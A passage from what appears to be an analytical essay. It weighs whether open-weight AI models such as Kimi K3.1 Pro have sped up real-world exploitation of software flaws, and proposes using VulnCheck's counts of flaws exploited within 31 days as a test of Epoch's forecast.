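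Saxe was probably early about GLM-5.2, which was well short of Mythos Preview. A delay fits the later evidence better than the other two readings do. The capabilities spread between August and November, the Firefox experiment showed that they work against current software, and attackers need time to adopt new tools. Even at the faster pace Garrity measured, half of exploited flaws take more than 80 days to show signs of attack. Eighty days after the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights is late January 2027, so the figures available in early December could hardly show the model's effect.

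A delay is also a convenient explanation, because one can always say that the attacks are still to come. VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication can test this explanation. The count stayed close to 200 through the first half of 2026, and chance alone would rarely push it above about 230. If it stays near 200 through the first half of 2027, with Kimi K3.1 Pro freely available and most organisations patching no faster than before, Epoch's forecast will look wrong. A jump to 300 or 400 would support the forecast, especially if most of the increase came from flaws that already had public fixes when the attacks began.
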